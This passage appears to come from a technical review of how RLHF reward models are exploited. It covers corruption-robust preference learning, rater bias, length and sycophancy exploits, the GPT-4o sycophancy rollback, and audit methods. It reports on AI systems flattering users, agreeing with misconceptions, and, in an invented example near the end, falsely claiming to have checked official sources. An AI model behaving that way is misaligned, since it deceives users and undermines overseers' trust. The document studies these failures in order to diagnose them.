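In a harsher setting, each label has a probability α of coming from an arbitrary, possibly malicious source. *SquareχPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing the usual logarithmic loss with the squared difference between the predicted probability and the label. The logarithmic loss has no upper limit, so a single corrupted label can have a very large effect, whereas the squared loss never exceeds 1. For example, if the model gives the recorded choice a probability of 0.1%, the logarithmic loss is 6.9 and the squared loss is just under 1.

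Zhou and colleagues proved that, with unlimited comparisons, the regret of this method is at most on the order of κ√α. Weng and colleagues analyzed the same algorithm more carefully and lowered the bound to κα, which is ten times smaller when 1% of labels are corrupt. They also showed that no method can improve on α by more than the factor κ. It is still unknown whether the usual logarithmic loss has a comparable guarantee.

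The factor κ is large. It equals e^(2R)·(V/R)·√C, where R is the maximum reward and V, which is at least R, bounds the reward gaps that the policies can imply. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and C is 9, κ is at least 22. With 1% of labels corrupt, the floor is at least 0.22. With 5% corrupt, the floor exceeds 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

Developers can compute the algorithm's loss without knowing α. But the theorem assumes "a proper choice" of the penalty weight, and by the rule derived above, the best weight depends on how much error remains with unlimited data. Weng and colleagues remark that a misspecified model class would add a term to such bounds, but don't work out its size.

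### When the adversary can choose which comparisons to change

Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, consider an attacker who inspects the whole dataset and then alters up to a share α of the comparisons, including the responses themselves. Such an attacker can do more damage by concentrating the changes on one kind of response. The defence has three steps:

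1. Fit the reward by trimmed maximum likelihood, which discards the share α of comparisons that fit worst.
2. Build a confidence set around the estimate. Except where the data cover every feature well, widen it in proportion to α.
3. Choose a pessimistic policy using methods that also tolerate corrupted data.

The guarantee depends heavily on how well the data cover the features that determine the reward. The last column omits constants, including the number of features and the length of the task.

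| Coverage condition | Order of the remaining regret | Value when α = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| The comparisons vary substantially in every feature | α · e^√(log(1/α)) | 0.09 |
| The data cover the average features of the best policy | √α | 0.10 |
| The data cover each feature in proportion to its use by the best policy | α^(1/4) | 0.32 |

Mandal and colleagues describe the first rate as almost proportional to α, which is true for extremely small α. At α = 1%, the rate is hardly better than √α. All three results assume that rewards and transitions are linear in known features, and the algorithms take α as an input. The researchers tested the approach only in a simulated grid world and left language models to future work.

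*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) uses a similar likelihood argument for several agents. It bounds the effect of corrupted trajectories in terms of their share of the data and the largest possible reward. If that share stays the same, the bound doesn't shrink as the dataset grows.

### Mistakes that all point the same way

These theorems apply to systematic bias, which is a kind of corruption, but they guarantee very little. Suppose B wins 60% of its comparisons with A, and developers know only what share of the labels is corrupt. The table shows which uncorrupted choice rates could have produced this result.

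| Corrupted share of labels | Uncorrupted choice rate for B | B's true lead |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 58% to 63% | 0.32 to 0.54 |
| 10% | 56% to 67% | 0.22 to 0.69 |
| 20% | 50% to 75% | 0 to 1.10 |
| 33% | 40% to 90% | −0.41 to 2.20 |

If less than 20% of the labels are corrupt, B really is better. The bias in the padding example has the same effect as one-third of the labels always favouring B, which raises B's choice rate from 40% to 60%. The bound of Weng and colleagues then allows a regret of more than three times the whole range of rewards. This bound would be no tighter if raters saw padding in only 3% of comparisons, because α has to cover the worst-affected comparison. Mandal and colleagues instead measure corruption as a share of the whole dataset, so α would be 1% in this case.

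Methods that look for suspicious labels can make a shared bias worse. Suppose raters share a bias toward B, and B wins 6,000 of 10,000 comparisons with A. Trimmed maximum likelihood with α set to one-third discards the labels that fit worst, which are votes for A. This leaves 6,000 votes for B and 667 for A, and raises B's estimated lead from 0.4 to 2.2, or to the largest lead the model allows if that is smaller. Trimming works when corrupted labels contradict a pattern in the rest of the data, but when raters share a bias, their labels create the pattern and the accurate labels look like outliers.

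The wider confidence set would still include the true reward function. But with such a large α, it would also include nearly every other reward function, so pessimism would provide little basis for choosing one response over the other.

*Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives each comparison its own noise term, which can account for a surprising choice. A penalty keeps most of these terms at zero. The method combines this with pessimism and a penalty on length, and its reported error rates match the best known for clean data.

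In effect, the noise terms cap how strongly any one comparison can move the scores. With ordinary training, that strength equals the probability the model gave to the rejected response. If the fitted reward gives B a 60% chance of winning, votes for A have a strength of 0.6 and votes for B 0.4. A cap of 0.7 changes nothing, because both strengths are below it. A cap of 0.5 weakens only the votes for A, which raises B's estimated lead to 0.69.

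Chen and colleagues' length penalty could correct the bias towards padding, but only if developers knew that raters overvalue length, and by how much. In the Substance world, where the longer answer is better, the same penalty would introduce an error.

### A slightly wrong model of the rater

Another approach treats the bias as a mistake in the developers' model of how people choose. Maximum likelihood with the Bradley–Terry model assumes that raters' choices reflect the intended reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how much a small mistake in such a model can distort the inferred reward. They studied learning from demonstrations (records of a person performing a task) and measured the mistake by the KL divergence between the person's actual and assumed behaviour.

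The first theorem shows that a small error in the assumed model of human behaviour can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any dataset of continuous actions and any assumed model, there is a possible person whose behaviour diverges from the model by an arbitrarily small amount, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half of the largest squared distance between any two possible sets of parameters.

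The proof changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the dataset. If the actions are steering angles, for instance, the person might be unusually likely to choose precisely the recorded angles. These narrow spikes in probability density contain almost no probability, so the divergence stays tiny. But maximum likelihood uses only the density at the recorded angles, so the spikes completely change which reward fits best. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan consider such a coincidence unlikely in practice.

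The second theorem rules this out by assuming that the log-probability of every action curves downwards by at least c as the reward parameters change. The expected squared error in the parameters is then at most (2/c) times the divergence, so a more accurate model of people gives a tighter bound. In simulated tasks and a test with human demonstrations, small mistakes in the model did not cause large reward errors.

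The reasoning behind the second theorem also applies to comparisons with unlimited data. In the padding example, the unbiased model predicts that raters choose B 40% of the time, but they choose it 60% of the time. The divergence is only 0.08, yet this is enough to reverse the ranking. With c at about 0.18, the theorem limits the squared error in B's lead to 0.9, and the actual squared error is 0.64. To guarantee an error below 0.1 in B's lead, the model would have to predict raters' choice rates to within about two percentage points.

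### A limit on what feedback can carry

Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, treats the rater as a communication channel with limited capacity. What a person wants first becomes an internal judgement, and the judgement then becomes a label. Each stage can lose information. Suppose there are M equally likely standards that developers might intend, and that acting on the wrong one costs at least Δ while acting on the right one costs nothing. If the feedback carries at most K nats of information about the standard, the expected loss is at least

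Δ · ( 1 − (K + log 2) / log M )

or zero, if this expression is negative. With 1,000 possible standards and a single yes-or-no answer, K is at most 0.69 and the loss is at least 0.8Δ.

Cao concludes that adding labels alone can't overcome this limit, but the proof gives the learner only one feedback signal for each standard it has to identify. Nine separate yes-or-no answers about the same standard could carry 6.2 nats, which would reduce the bound to zero. The conclusion holds for repeated labels only if they all come from the same internal judgement and that judgement has already lost the necessary information. A shared bias towards padding meets this condition, because raters who can't tell padding from substance will fail in the same way each time.

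The formula is also weak when there are few possibilities. With only the Padding and Substance worlds, M is 2 and the bound is zero, even if the labels carry no information about which world is real. The earlier two-world argument gives a positive loss in that case.

### What developers have to know in advance

Every bound includes at least one quantity that developers have to supply or assume.

| Result | Floor with unlimited data | What developers have to know |
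|---|---|---|
| Error-transfer inequality with a penalty on C | Order of e√C | The misspecification error and the coverage of a good policy |
| Amortila and colleagues, alternative to least squares | Order of ζ | That some function in the class is close to the truth everywhere |
| Hong, Wang and colleagues | Order of ζ²/λ per round | The largest error of the best function, or a range of guesses |
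| Weng and colleagues, random flips | None | The flip rate |
| Weng and colleagues, corrupted labels | Order of κα | A suitable penalty weight, and α to judge the result |
| Mandal and colleagues | Between about α and α^(1/4) | The corrupted share, the features and how well the data cover them |
| Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, second theorem | (2/c) times the divergence | How people's choices really depend on reward |
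| Cao | Δ(1 − (K + log 2)/log M) | The capacity of the feedback and the range of possible standards |

Developers can estimate some of these quantities by collecting more labels. If 1,000 raters from the same population compare one pair of responses, their choices determine the label reward gap to within about 0.13 points, with 95% confidence. Repeating this for a sample of pairs would show how far the reward model is from the label reward on reference responses. Class error is the part of that difference that remains as the training set grows.

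Developers can't use the same exercise to estimate α or the label bias in e, because the additional raters would make the same mistakes. To estimate those, they need better raters or prior knowledge of how the raters go wrong.

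## Whether length and sycophancy exploits shrink with more data and larger reward models

An exploit that comes from estimation error should fade as developers collect more comparisons, while one that comes from label bias should level off at a point that depends on the raters. Researchers have studied length and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering users who need a correction) closely enough to check this. Reward models rely less on length as they and their datasets grow, and more careful labels appear to reduce that reliance further. Much of the sycophancy seems to come from the labels, so more data from the same raters will probably help less.

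The check requires separating the raters' own preference for a trait from the reward model's exaggeration of it. In the earlier padding example, raters' choices give the longer response a 0.4-point lead. If the fitted reward gives it a 1-point lead, the other 0.6 points are exaggeration. Enough data should remove this exaggeration if the reward model can represent the label reward. The 0.4 points would remain, whether they are label bias, as in the Padding world, or a legitimate preference, as in the Substance world.

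### Length in early open reward models

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked how much of the improvement from PPO comes from longer output. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to the same question. In Stack, the preference labels came from votes on the StackExchange question-and-answer forums. In RLCD, a language model wrote one response under a helpful prompt and another under an unhelpful one, and the first counted as preferred.

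To separate the effect of length from other improvements, the researchers sorted responses into bands 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward rose within each band.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 19,600 | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| Share of labels that favour the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
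| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of reward gain within length bands | 2% | 53% | 27% |

Length therefore explains about 98% of the reward gain on WebGPT, 47% on Stack and 73% on RLCD. The Stack figure may be lower partly because the starting model's responses were already close to the length limit.

Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded responses only for being close to a target length. AI judges preferred the resulting policies to the starting models 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. For policies trained with ordinary reward models, the figures were 58%, 58% and 63%. The judges may have favoured length, but that can't fully explain these results, because picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model helped significantly only on Stack.

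The labels favored longer responses only slightly. On WebGPT, raters chose the longer response 55.7% of the time, which implies a lead of about 0.2 points. But reward can correlate strongly with length even when the preference for length is weak. A reward model that had learned only length could have a correlation close to 1, and it would predict 55.7% of the WebGPT choices. The actual reward model predicted 61.5%, so it had learned little besides length. If it learned more of what raters care about, length would explain less of its scores.

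One of several remedies the researchers tried was to discard comparisons until longer and shorter responses won equally often at each difference in length. On WebGPT this removed the correlation between reward and length, but the reward model's accuracy was only 52.6%, little better than chance. It worked well on Stack, where the policy's responses averaged 148 tokens, shorter than the starting model's, and beat those from ordinary PPO 57% of the time. On RLCD the correlation stayed at 0.62 even though the labels no longer favoured length overall.

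Another remedy was to add artificial comparisons between a response to the prompt and a response to a different prompt, with the relevant response marked as better. On WebGPT, this halved the correlation with length to 0.35 and raised accuracy by one point. Much of the original reliance on length was therefore unnecessary for predicting raters' choices.

### Length with 15 million comparisons

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of labels as the Stack dataset, but with about 15 million pairs instead of 100,000. For each StackExchange question, they took two answers and treated the one with more net votes as preferred. They trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, using each pair only once.

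Very early in training, a reward model predicted 82% of the voters' choices when the longer answer won, but only 57% when the shorter one won. Accuracy on pairs where the shorter answer won then rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training pairs, while accuracy on the other pairs stayed about the same. The reward model started with a shortcut that worked for most pairs and needed far more data to learn the exceptions.

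The reward model's choices also became less correlated with length and with markdown formatting, such as lists and headings, as the data and the model grew. When the researchers used the reward models to select the best of 256 responses to test prompts, the selected responses became shorter with more training, and the 72-billion-parameter model selected shorter ones than the 7-billion-parameter model.

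Both correlations remained higher than in the voters' choices. Wang and colleagues interpret the difference as over-reliance on style, but part of it would remain even with a perfect reward model, because a reward model always picks the response it scores higher, while voters are inconsistent. If voters chose the longer answer 60% of the time and nothing else predicted their choices, a perfect reward model would pick the longer answer every time. Its choices would have a correlation of 1 with length, compared with 0.2 for the voters'. The downward trend is better evidence because it shows that the reward models learned other features that predict votes.

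On tests with deliberately flawed but well-written answers, the loss fell steadily at every model size as the training data grew. Wang and colleagues suggest that such weaknesses in reward models "may stem from insufficient training data". On tests of subjective preference, however, the loss levelled off early or rose.

Differences between groups of raters explain part of this. Users of the chatbot comparison site Chatbot Arena were sensitive to style, as was GPT-4 when it supplied the labels. As the reward models relied less on style, they agreed less with both. Adjusting for style substantially changed the results for these two groups but hardly changed those for HelpSteer2, a dataset that trained annotators labeled under strict quality control. After the adjustment, the largest model generally did better than the 7-billion-parameter one, but further training still brought no improvement.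 More data moves a reward model towards the preferences of the people who supplied it, which other people may not share.

### More data compared with better labels

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) varied both the quality and the number of the labels. They gathered 40 million public comparisons and kept 26 million after checking. People labeled a small part of the data. Language models then labeled more, using similar human-labeled examples as a guide, and automatic consistency checks filtered the rest. The researchers trained eight reward models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

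RM-Bench measures how much style misleads a reward model. Each test pair contains a correct response and an incorrect one. In the easy condition the correct response has the more elaborate style, in the normal condition the styles match, and in the hard condition the incorrect response has the more elaborate style. A reward model that ignored style would be equally accurate in all three conditions.

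| Reward model | Training pairs | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Skywork model, Gemma 27B | About 80,000 | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% | 46.8 |
| V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 26 million | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% | 35.5 |
| V2, Qwen3 1.7B | 26 million | 93.0% | 83.4% | 59.7% | 33.3 |
| V2, Qwen3 4B | 26 million | 92.1% | 84.7% | 67.9% | 24.2 |
| V2, Qwen3 8B | 26 million | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% | 21.8 |
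| V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 26 million | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% | 10.5 |

With the data fixed, the gap shrank as the reward models grew. But the old 27-billion-parameter model had a larger gap than the smallest new one, so size alone did not guarantee a smaller gap. The starting model also mattered, since two reward models of about 8 billion parameters, built from different starting models and trained on the same pairs, had gaps of 21.8 and 10.5 points.

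In an experiment with an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not produce a better reward model than the small, carefully labeled set the researchers had started with. Adding checked pairs kept improving the results. The researchers also took pairs that their checks had rejected, swapped the preferred and rejected responses, and added them to the training data. This narrowed the Llama model's gap on RM-Bench from 10.5 points to 4.1. Swapping the labels helps only if most of them were wrong, so these were not errors that cancel out.

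How people checked the labels mattered too. Starting from a reward model with an average benchmark score of 71.0, the researchers compared three procedures:

| What the annotators had | Gain in average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two responses | 0.4 |
| The same, plus a description of what a good response needs | 1.1 |
| The full procedure, including search engines and AI assistants | 3.2 |

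The three groups of comparisons differed by up to 0.6 points before this test, so the gain of 0.4 could be due to chance. Preference raters usually see only the conversation and the responses. These results suggest that the labels, rather than the size of the dataset, often limit current reward models. But the scores cover many abilities, so they don't show how much of the gain came from the models relying less on style.

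### Traits that reward models overrate

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared people's judgments with those of reward models on five traits: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. A language model rewrote responses to increase one trait while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per trait, and the majority decided. The four reward models had 2 to 27 billion parameters, and all were trained on the older Skywork data.

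Across the five traits, people were slightly less likely to choose the response with more of the trait (average correlation −0.12), while reward models were more likely to choose it (+0.36). The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of all pairs, and on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. Inconsistent raters can't explain a rate above one half, because a reward model that had learned each pair's true choice probabilities would agree with the majority at least half the time on average.

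The reward models exaggerated some preferences more than others. They preferred the version rewritten as a list 89.5% of the time, but people liked lists too, and the models disagreed with them on only about 15% of pairs. The models favoured the sycophantic version about as often as people did. They chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, but disagreed substantially with people about which pairs it was better in.

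Part of the excess probably came from the training labels. When only one of two responses used jargon, the labels favoured it 54.4% of the time, and when only one used a list, they favoured it 65.5% of the time. Different people supplied these labels and judged the rewritten pairs, so some of the disagreement may be between the two groups of raters rather than between raters and the reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues report averages over the four reward models, which don't show whether the excess was smaller in the larger ones.

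The researchers then tried to remove the biases. They took training pairs in which neither response showed a trait, rewrote the rejected response to show it strongly, and trained the reward model to prefer the originally preferred response. Disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no change on a general benchmark. Most of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon, where disagreement fell by 22.8 and 17.1 points. For length, it fell by only 3.4 points.

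For lists and sycophancy, disagreement rose by about four or five points. The reward models had not been overrating those traits, so the new training made the models score them lower than people did. Adding comparisons that penalize a trait means deciding how much that trait should count. A useful correction brings reward models closer to the raters if the models only exaggerate the raters' preferences, but has to move them away from the raters if the raters themselves are biased.

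### How much raters reward agreement

Sycophancy is harder to measure than length, because agreeing with a correct statement is not sycophantic. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore used a language model to grade both how strongly each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid, across three sets of human preferences. The table shows how much more often people preferred the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one.

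| Dataset | Who judged | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6 points | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of the site | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two responses were most often equally agreeable. The overall preference for agreement was weak, and in HH-RLHF and Community Alignment it was stronger for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones. Chatbot Arena users, however, clearly favoured responses that endorsed mistaken moral claims. How much sycophancy would remain with unlimited data therefore depends on whom developers ask and how they ask. These figures don't control for the responses' other qualities, so some agreeable responses may have won for other reasons.

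Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise the possibility that a reward model trained mostly on valid claims learns that agreement is good in general. This would be an error in generalization rather than a bias in the labels. More examples of mistaken users could fix it if raters preferred responses that corrected them.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) wrote prompts in which users stated one of 266 misconceptions, and compared reward model scores for persuasive responses that agreed with the user and responses that corrected them. The reward model used to train Claude 2, an early Anthropic assistant, scored the agreeing response above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time, partly because it favored more detailed responses. The agreeing response usually scored below corrections that explained the mistake, but it still scored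 higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

Crowdworkers also preferred corrections that included an explanation overall, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They could not use the internet, and they had not stated the misconceptions themselves. More labels from such raters would therefore help least on the questions where users most need correcting. The test was deliberately difficult because a reward model had selected each response that agreed with a misconception from 4,096 attempts.

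The Claude 2 reward model also encoded information about truth that its ordinary scores didn't fully reflect. When Sharma and colleagues added an opening exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers, the responses it scored highest were less sycophantic. The model was trained on a mixture of human and AI judgements, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the remaining error came from the human ones.

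Replacing human raters with AI judges can increase sycophancy. In the rewriting experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, AI judges preferred the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model against AI judges whose instructions either emphasized or played down values such as supportiveness and empathy. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was about 3 points higher when the instructions emphasized those values than when they played them down.

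### How optimization amplifies a small preference

Even a slight preference for agreement can have a large effect on the policy. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive this effect for a reward model with unlimited data and no limits on what it can represent. Estimation error and class error are then both zero, so any sycophancy in the reward comes from the raters.

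Take a prompt that contains a false belief. Let p be the reference policy's chance of agreeing with it. Optimization under a KL penalty of strength λ weights each response by e^(r/λ), as before, so the chance of agreeing changes by

p(1 − p) · (M₁ − M₀) / Z

where M₁ is the average of e^(r/λ) over responses that agree, M₀ is the average over responses that correct the user, and Z is the average over all responses. Agreement increases whenever M₁ exceeds M₀. The factor p(1 − p) means that optimization changes little when the reference policy almost always agrees or almost always corrects, unless the difference in reward is large.

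For example, suppose the reference policy agrees 20% of the time, all agreeing responses have one reward, and all corrections have another. The table shows how often the optimized policy agrees.

| Raters choose agreement | Lead in reward | Policy agrees, λ = 1 | Policy agrees, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | −0.2 | 17% | 3% |
| 50% | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 55% | 0.2 | 23% | 65% |
| 60% | 0.4 | 27% | 94% |

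In the same example, suppose raters choose agreement 55% of the time but a poorly trained reward model exaggerates agreement's reward lead to 0.4. The policy then agrees 94% of the time at λ = 0.1. More data could remove the exaggeration and lower this to 65%, which is still more than three times the starting rate. Optimization can therefore greatly amplify a preference even when the reward model matches the raters.

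Weak optimization makes agreeing responses more common if their average reward is higher than that of correcting responses. With unlimited data, the difference in average reward equals the average log-odds that raters choose an agreeing response over a correcting one. A few very good corrections in the reference policy's output can therefore outweigh a mild preference for flattery. Suppose the policy produces ten equally common corrections, and raters choose agreement 60% of the time over nine of them but only 1% of the time over the tenth, which is excellent. The average log-odds are then about −0.1, so weak optimization reduces agreement.

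Shapira and colleagues compared the rewards that public reward models gave to sycophantic and corrective responses. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer, and generated 64 agreeing responses and 64 corrections for each. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Best-of-n sampling increased sycophancy on those prompts as n grew and reduced it on the others.

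This helps explain the mixed results Sharma and colleagues found when they optimized against the Claude 2 reward model. Best-of-n sampling reduced some forms of sycophancy, while reinforcement learning increased others. However, the leads were measured using fitted rewards, so they may include exaggeration as well as rater bias.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that sycophancy is worse when the same person writes the prompt and labels the responses, because people may favour answers that match their own mistakes. The results from Chatbot Arena fit this idea, since its users vote on answers to their own questions. But the three datasets differ in many other ways, and nobody in these studies varied only whether the prompt writer labelled the responses.

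### Sycophancy that comes from earlier training

Not all sycophancy in a finished model comes from optimizing a reward. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage of three open models with 3, 7 and 8 billion parameters. They tested each model on factual questions, opinions and personal advice, which gave nine comparisons.

Training on preferences raised sycophancy in only four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 points. After the previous stage, in which the models learned to imitate example responses, each score was already at least 92% of its level after preference training. In one model, the largest increase on the opinion test came from a final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

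These results limit what researchers can infer about a reward model from sycophancy in the released model. They don't contradict the amplification mechanism, which requires both a tilted reward and enough optimization. The data are also consistent with some influence from raters. In all three model families, a measure of sycophancy based on the model's internal activity was higher on average for preferred responses than for rejected ones. Many of the example responses also came from other language models that had gone through preference training. Yang and colleagues caution that larger models may behave differently.

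### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A product with many users can collect far more feedback than research datasets contain. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week when the company released an update that flattered them too much. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the cause more fully.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

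OpenAI's standard evaluations before release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the model's instructions. It began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

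Scarce data is unlikely to explain this failure. The trial users' approval was consistent with the new reward signal, as one would expect if both reflected the same preference for agreement. The testers who noticed a problem were using a different standard.

OpenAI described its assessment as preliminary and did not say how many ratings it had used. It also did not isolate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, so its account is not a controlled test. The way it combined the reward signals may have mattered as much as the bias in any one of them.

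### Scales that remain untested

Gao and colleagues varied both data and model size in their gold-model experiments, but their labels had no bias that could stop exploits from shrinking beyond some point. Studies of real preferences cover larger scales, but with important gaps.

| Study | Source of labels | Training pairs | Reward model parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singhal and colleagues | Raters, forum votes or contrasting prompts | 19,600 to 100,000 | 7 billion |
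| Bharadwaj and colleagues | Several public datasets | About 80,000 | 2 to 27 billion |
| Wang and colleagues | Forum votes | Up to 15 million | 1.5 to 72 billion |
| Liu and colleagues | People and AI judges | Up to 26 million | 0.6 to 8 billion |

None of these studies tested length or style beyond 72 billion parameters, and none trained a reward model larger than 8 billion parameters on tens of millions of checked comparisons. The 15 million forum votes also differ from comparisons by paid raters, who may reward length more or less than voters do.

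There is less direct evidence about sycophancy than about length. None of the studies described here increased the number of comparisons from a fixed group of raters and measured whether the reward for unwarranted agreement levelled off. The evidence that it would level off comes from the raters' own choices, theory and reward models of a single generation.

The evidence also does not cover strong optimization. The finding that larger, better-trained reward models select shorter responses comes from best-of-256 sampling, which moves the policy by at most about 4.6 nats of KL divergence. Reinforcement learning can move it much further, to responses where a reward model whose scores had seemed unaffected by style might again reward length.

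## How to tell whether an exploit comes from scarce data or biased raters

The studies of length and sycophancy describe traits across whole datasets and groups of reward models. A developer who finds a new exploit in one policy has to decide whether to collect more comparisons or find better raters. Splitting reward error into estimation error, class error and label bias suggests a procedure for deciding. The developer can show the exploit to both ordinary and careful raters, retrain the reward model on increasingly large samples, and then change the model and the labels one at a time. Several of the studies below carry out parts of this procedure, but none carries out all of it.

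The developer should first check whether the reward model favours the trait, because a policy can pick up a trait before any preference training, as Yang and colleagues found for sycophancy.

### Comparing ordinary and careful raters

The rater test uses pairs of responses that differ, as far as possible, only in the suspected exploit. To make each pair, the developer takes a response from the optimized policy that contains the exploit and rewrites it to remove the exploit. Ordinary raters, recruited like those who labelled the training data, compare the pairs under the usual conditions. Careful raters with relevant expertise compare the same pairs with more time and access to sources.

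| Ordinary raters | Careful raters | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the trait | Reject the trait | The reward model departs from its raters' preferences, because data were scarce or it generalized badly |
| Accept it | Reject it | The raters are biased |
| Accept it | Accept it | The trait may not be an exploit |
| Reject it | Accept it | The raters undervalue the trait, and the reward model's error happens to offset this |

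The pairs should come from the optimized policy because optimization can make raters less reliable, as Wen and colleagues found with time-limited raters.

Rewriting a response can change more than the trait. To reduce this problem, Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model add the trait to a response and then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewritten versions because any side effects of rewriting should appear in both.

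Their results also show why the developer should compare judgements pair by pair. People and reward models had a similar overall preference for sycophancy, but the models disagreed with the human majority on about 41% of the pairs. The gap between people and reward models on jargon and vagueness fits the first row of the table. Finding out whether people were too lenient on sycophancy would require a second group of careful raters, which the study did not have.

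The test can also make ordinary raters more careful. People liked jargon less in these controlled pairs than the training labels indicated, and Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that isolating a trait makes it easier to notice. Mixing the test pairs into ordinary labelling work would reduce this effect.

### Audits that search for unknown exploits

Researchers need a suspected trait before they can test raters for bias toward it. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) automates the search for such traits. A language model reads sampled responses and their scores and proposes traits that might raise the score. Other models rewrite responses to add or remove each trait. The search keeps traits that raise the reward but make an AI judge less likely to choose the response, then proposes variations on them.

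They applied this to the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-V2 reward model, trained on 26 million comparisons. Of the 17 candidate traits that reached the final test, 10 were significant for both the reward model and the judge. One was triple spacing between words in answers about politics. Probably few raters wanted that, so it looks like bad generalization that persisted despite the very large dataset.

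The reward model also scored answers about made-up events 2.5 points higher on average when they contained invented details, but the judge chose those answers only 16% of the time. The cause is less clear here, since ordinary raters who can't check facts may have rewarded invented details too. The audit had no human raters of either kind, so it can show that an exploit exists but not where it came from.

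The reward model's preferences also depended on the prompt. Adding a list raised the reward by 2.3 points for how-to questions but by almost nothing across a broad mixture of prompts. A rater test should therefore use the kind of prompt on which the exploit appeared. Wang and colleagues found that their search rarely turns up traits absent from the sampled responses, so an audit of ordinary samples could miss an exploit that appears only under strong optimization.

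*RewardExplainer* (2026) starts from pairs on which the reward model disagrees with a human label. It keeps a trait as an explanation only if editing the response to strengthen the trait and editing it to weaken the trait both change the score as predicted. This is good evidence that the trait drives the score. But a bias that the reward model shares with its raters produces no disagreement, so this search would tend to miss it.

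### Retraining on growing samples

The learning-curve test measures how much of the reward model's preference for a trait would remain with unlimited data. The developer trains reward models on samples of increasing size n and records the margin m, which is the average score of responses with the trait minus that of the same responses without it. The margins are then fitted with

m(n) = c + a·n^(−b)

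The second term shrinks as data accumulate, so c is the margin that would remain with unlimited data. An exploit by definition doesn't raise the intended reward, so a positive c indicates misspecification. Misspecification is still possible when c is zero or negative, because the trait may deserve a much lower score than c implies.

*Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data* (2026) fits the same formula to prediction error at seven sample sizes, with repeated runs. It requires the constant to be zero or more, which makes sense because error can't be negative. A margin can be negative, so restricting its constant in the same way could create false evidence of misspecification.

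The samples should not reuse the comparisons that trained the original reward model. The policy found the exploit by searching for responses that model overrates, so the exploit may come from chance errors in that one dataset. If so, reward models trained on fresh comparisons would show little or no margin on average, even at the original sample size. If the developer only adds data to the original sample, the errors remain and their effect fades slowly.

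### A worked example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a policy starts ending its answers by claiming it has checked its figures against official sources, which it cannot access. The developer trains several reward models at each sample size and averages their margins. Each average has a standard error of 0.03.

| Comparisons | Average margin for the false claim |
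|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1.30 |
| 10,000 | 1.01 |
| 20,000 | 0.80 |
| 40,000 | 0.65 |
| 80,000 | 0.55 |
| 160,000 | 0.48 |

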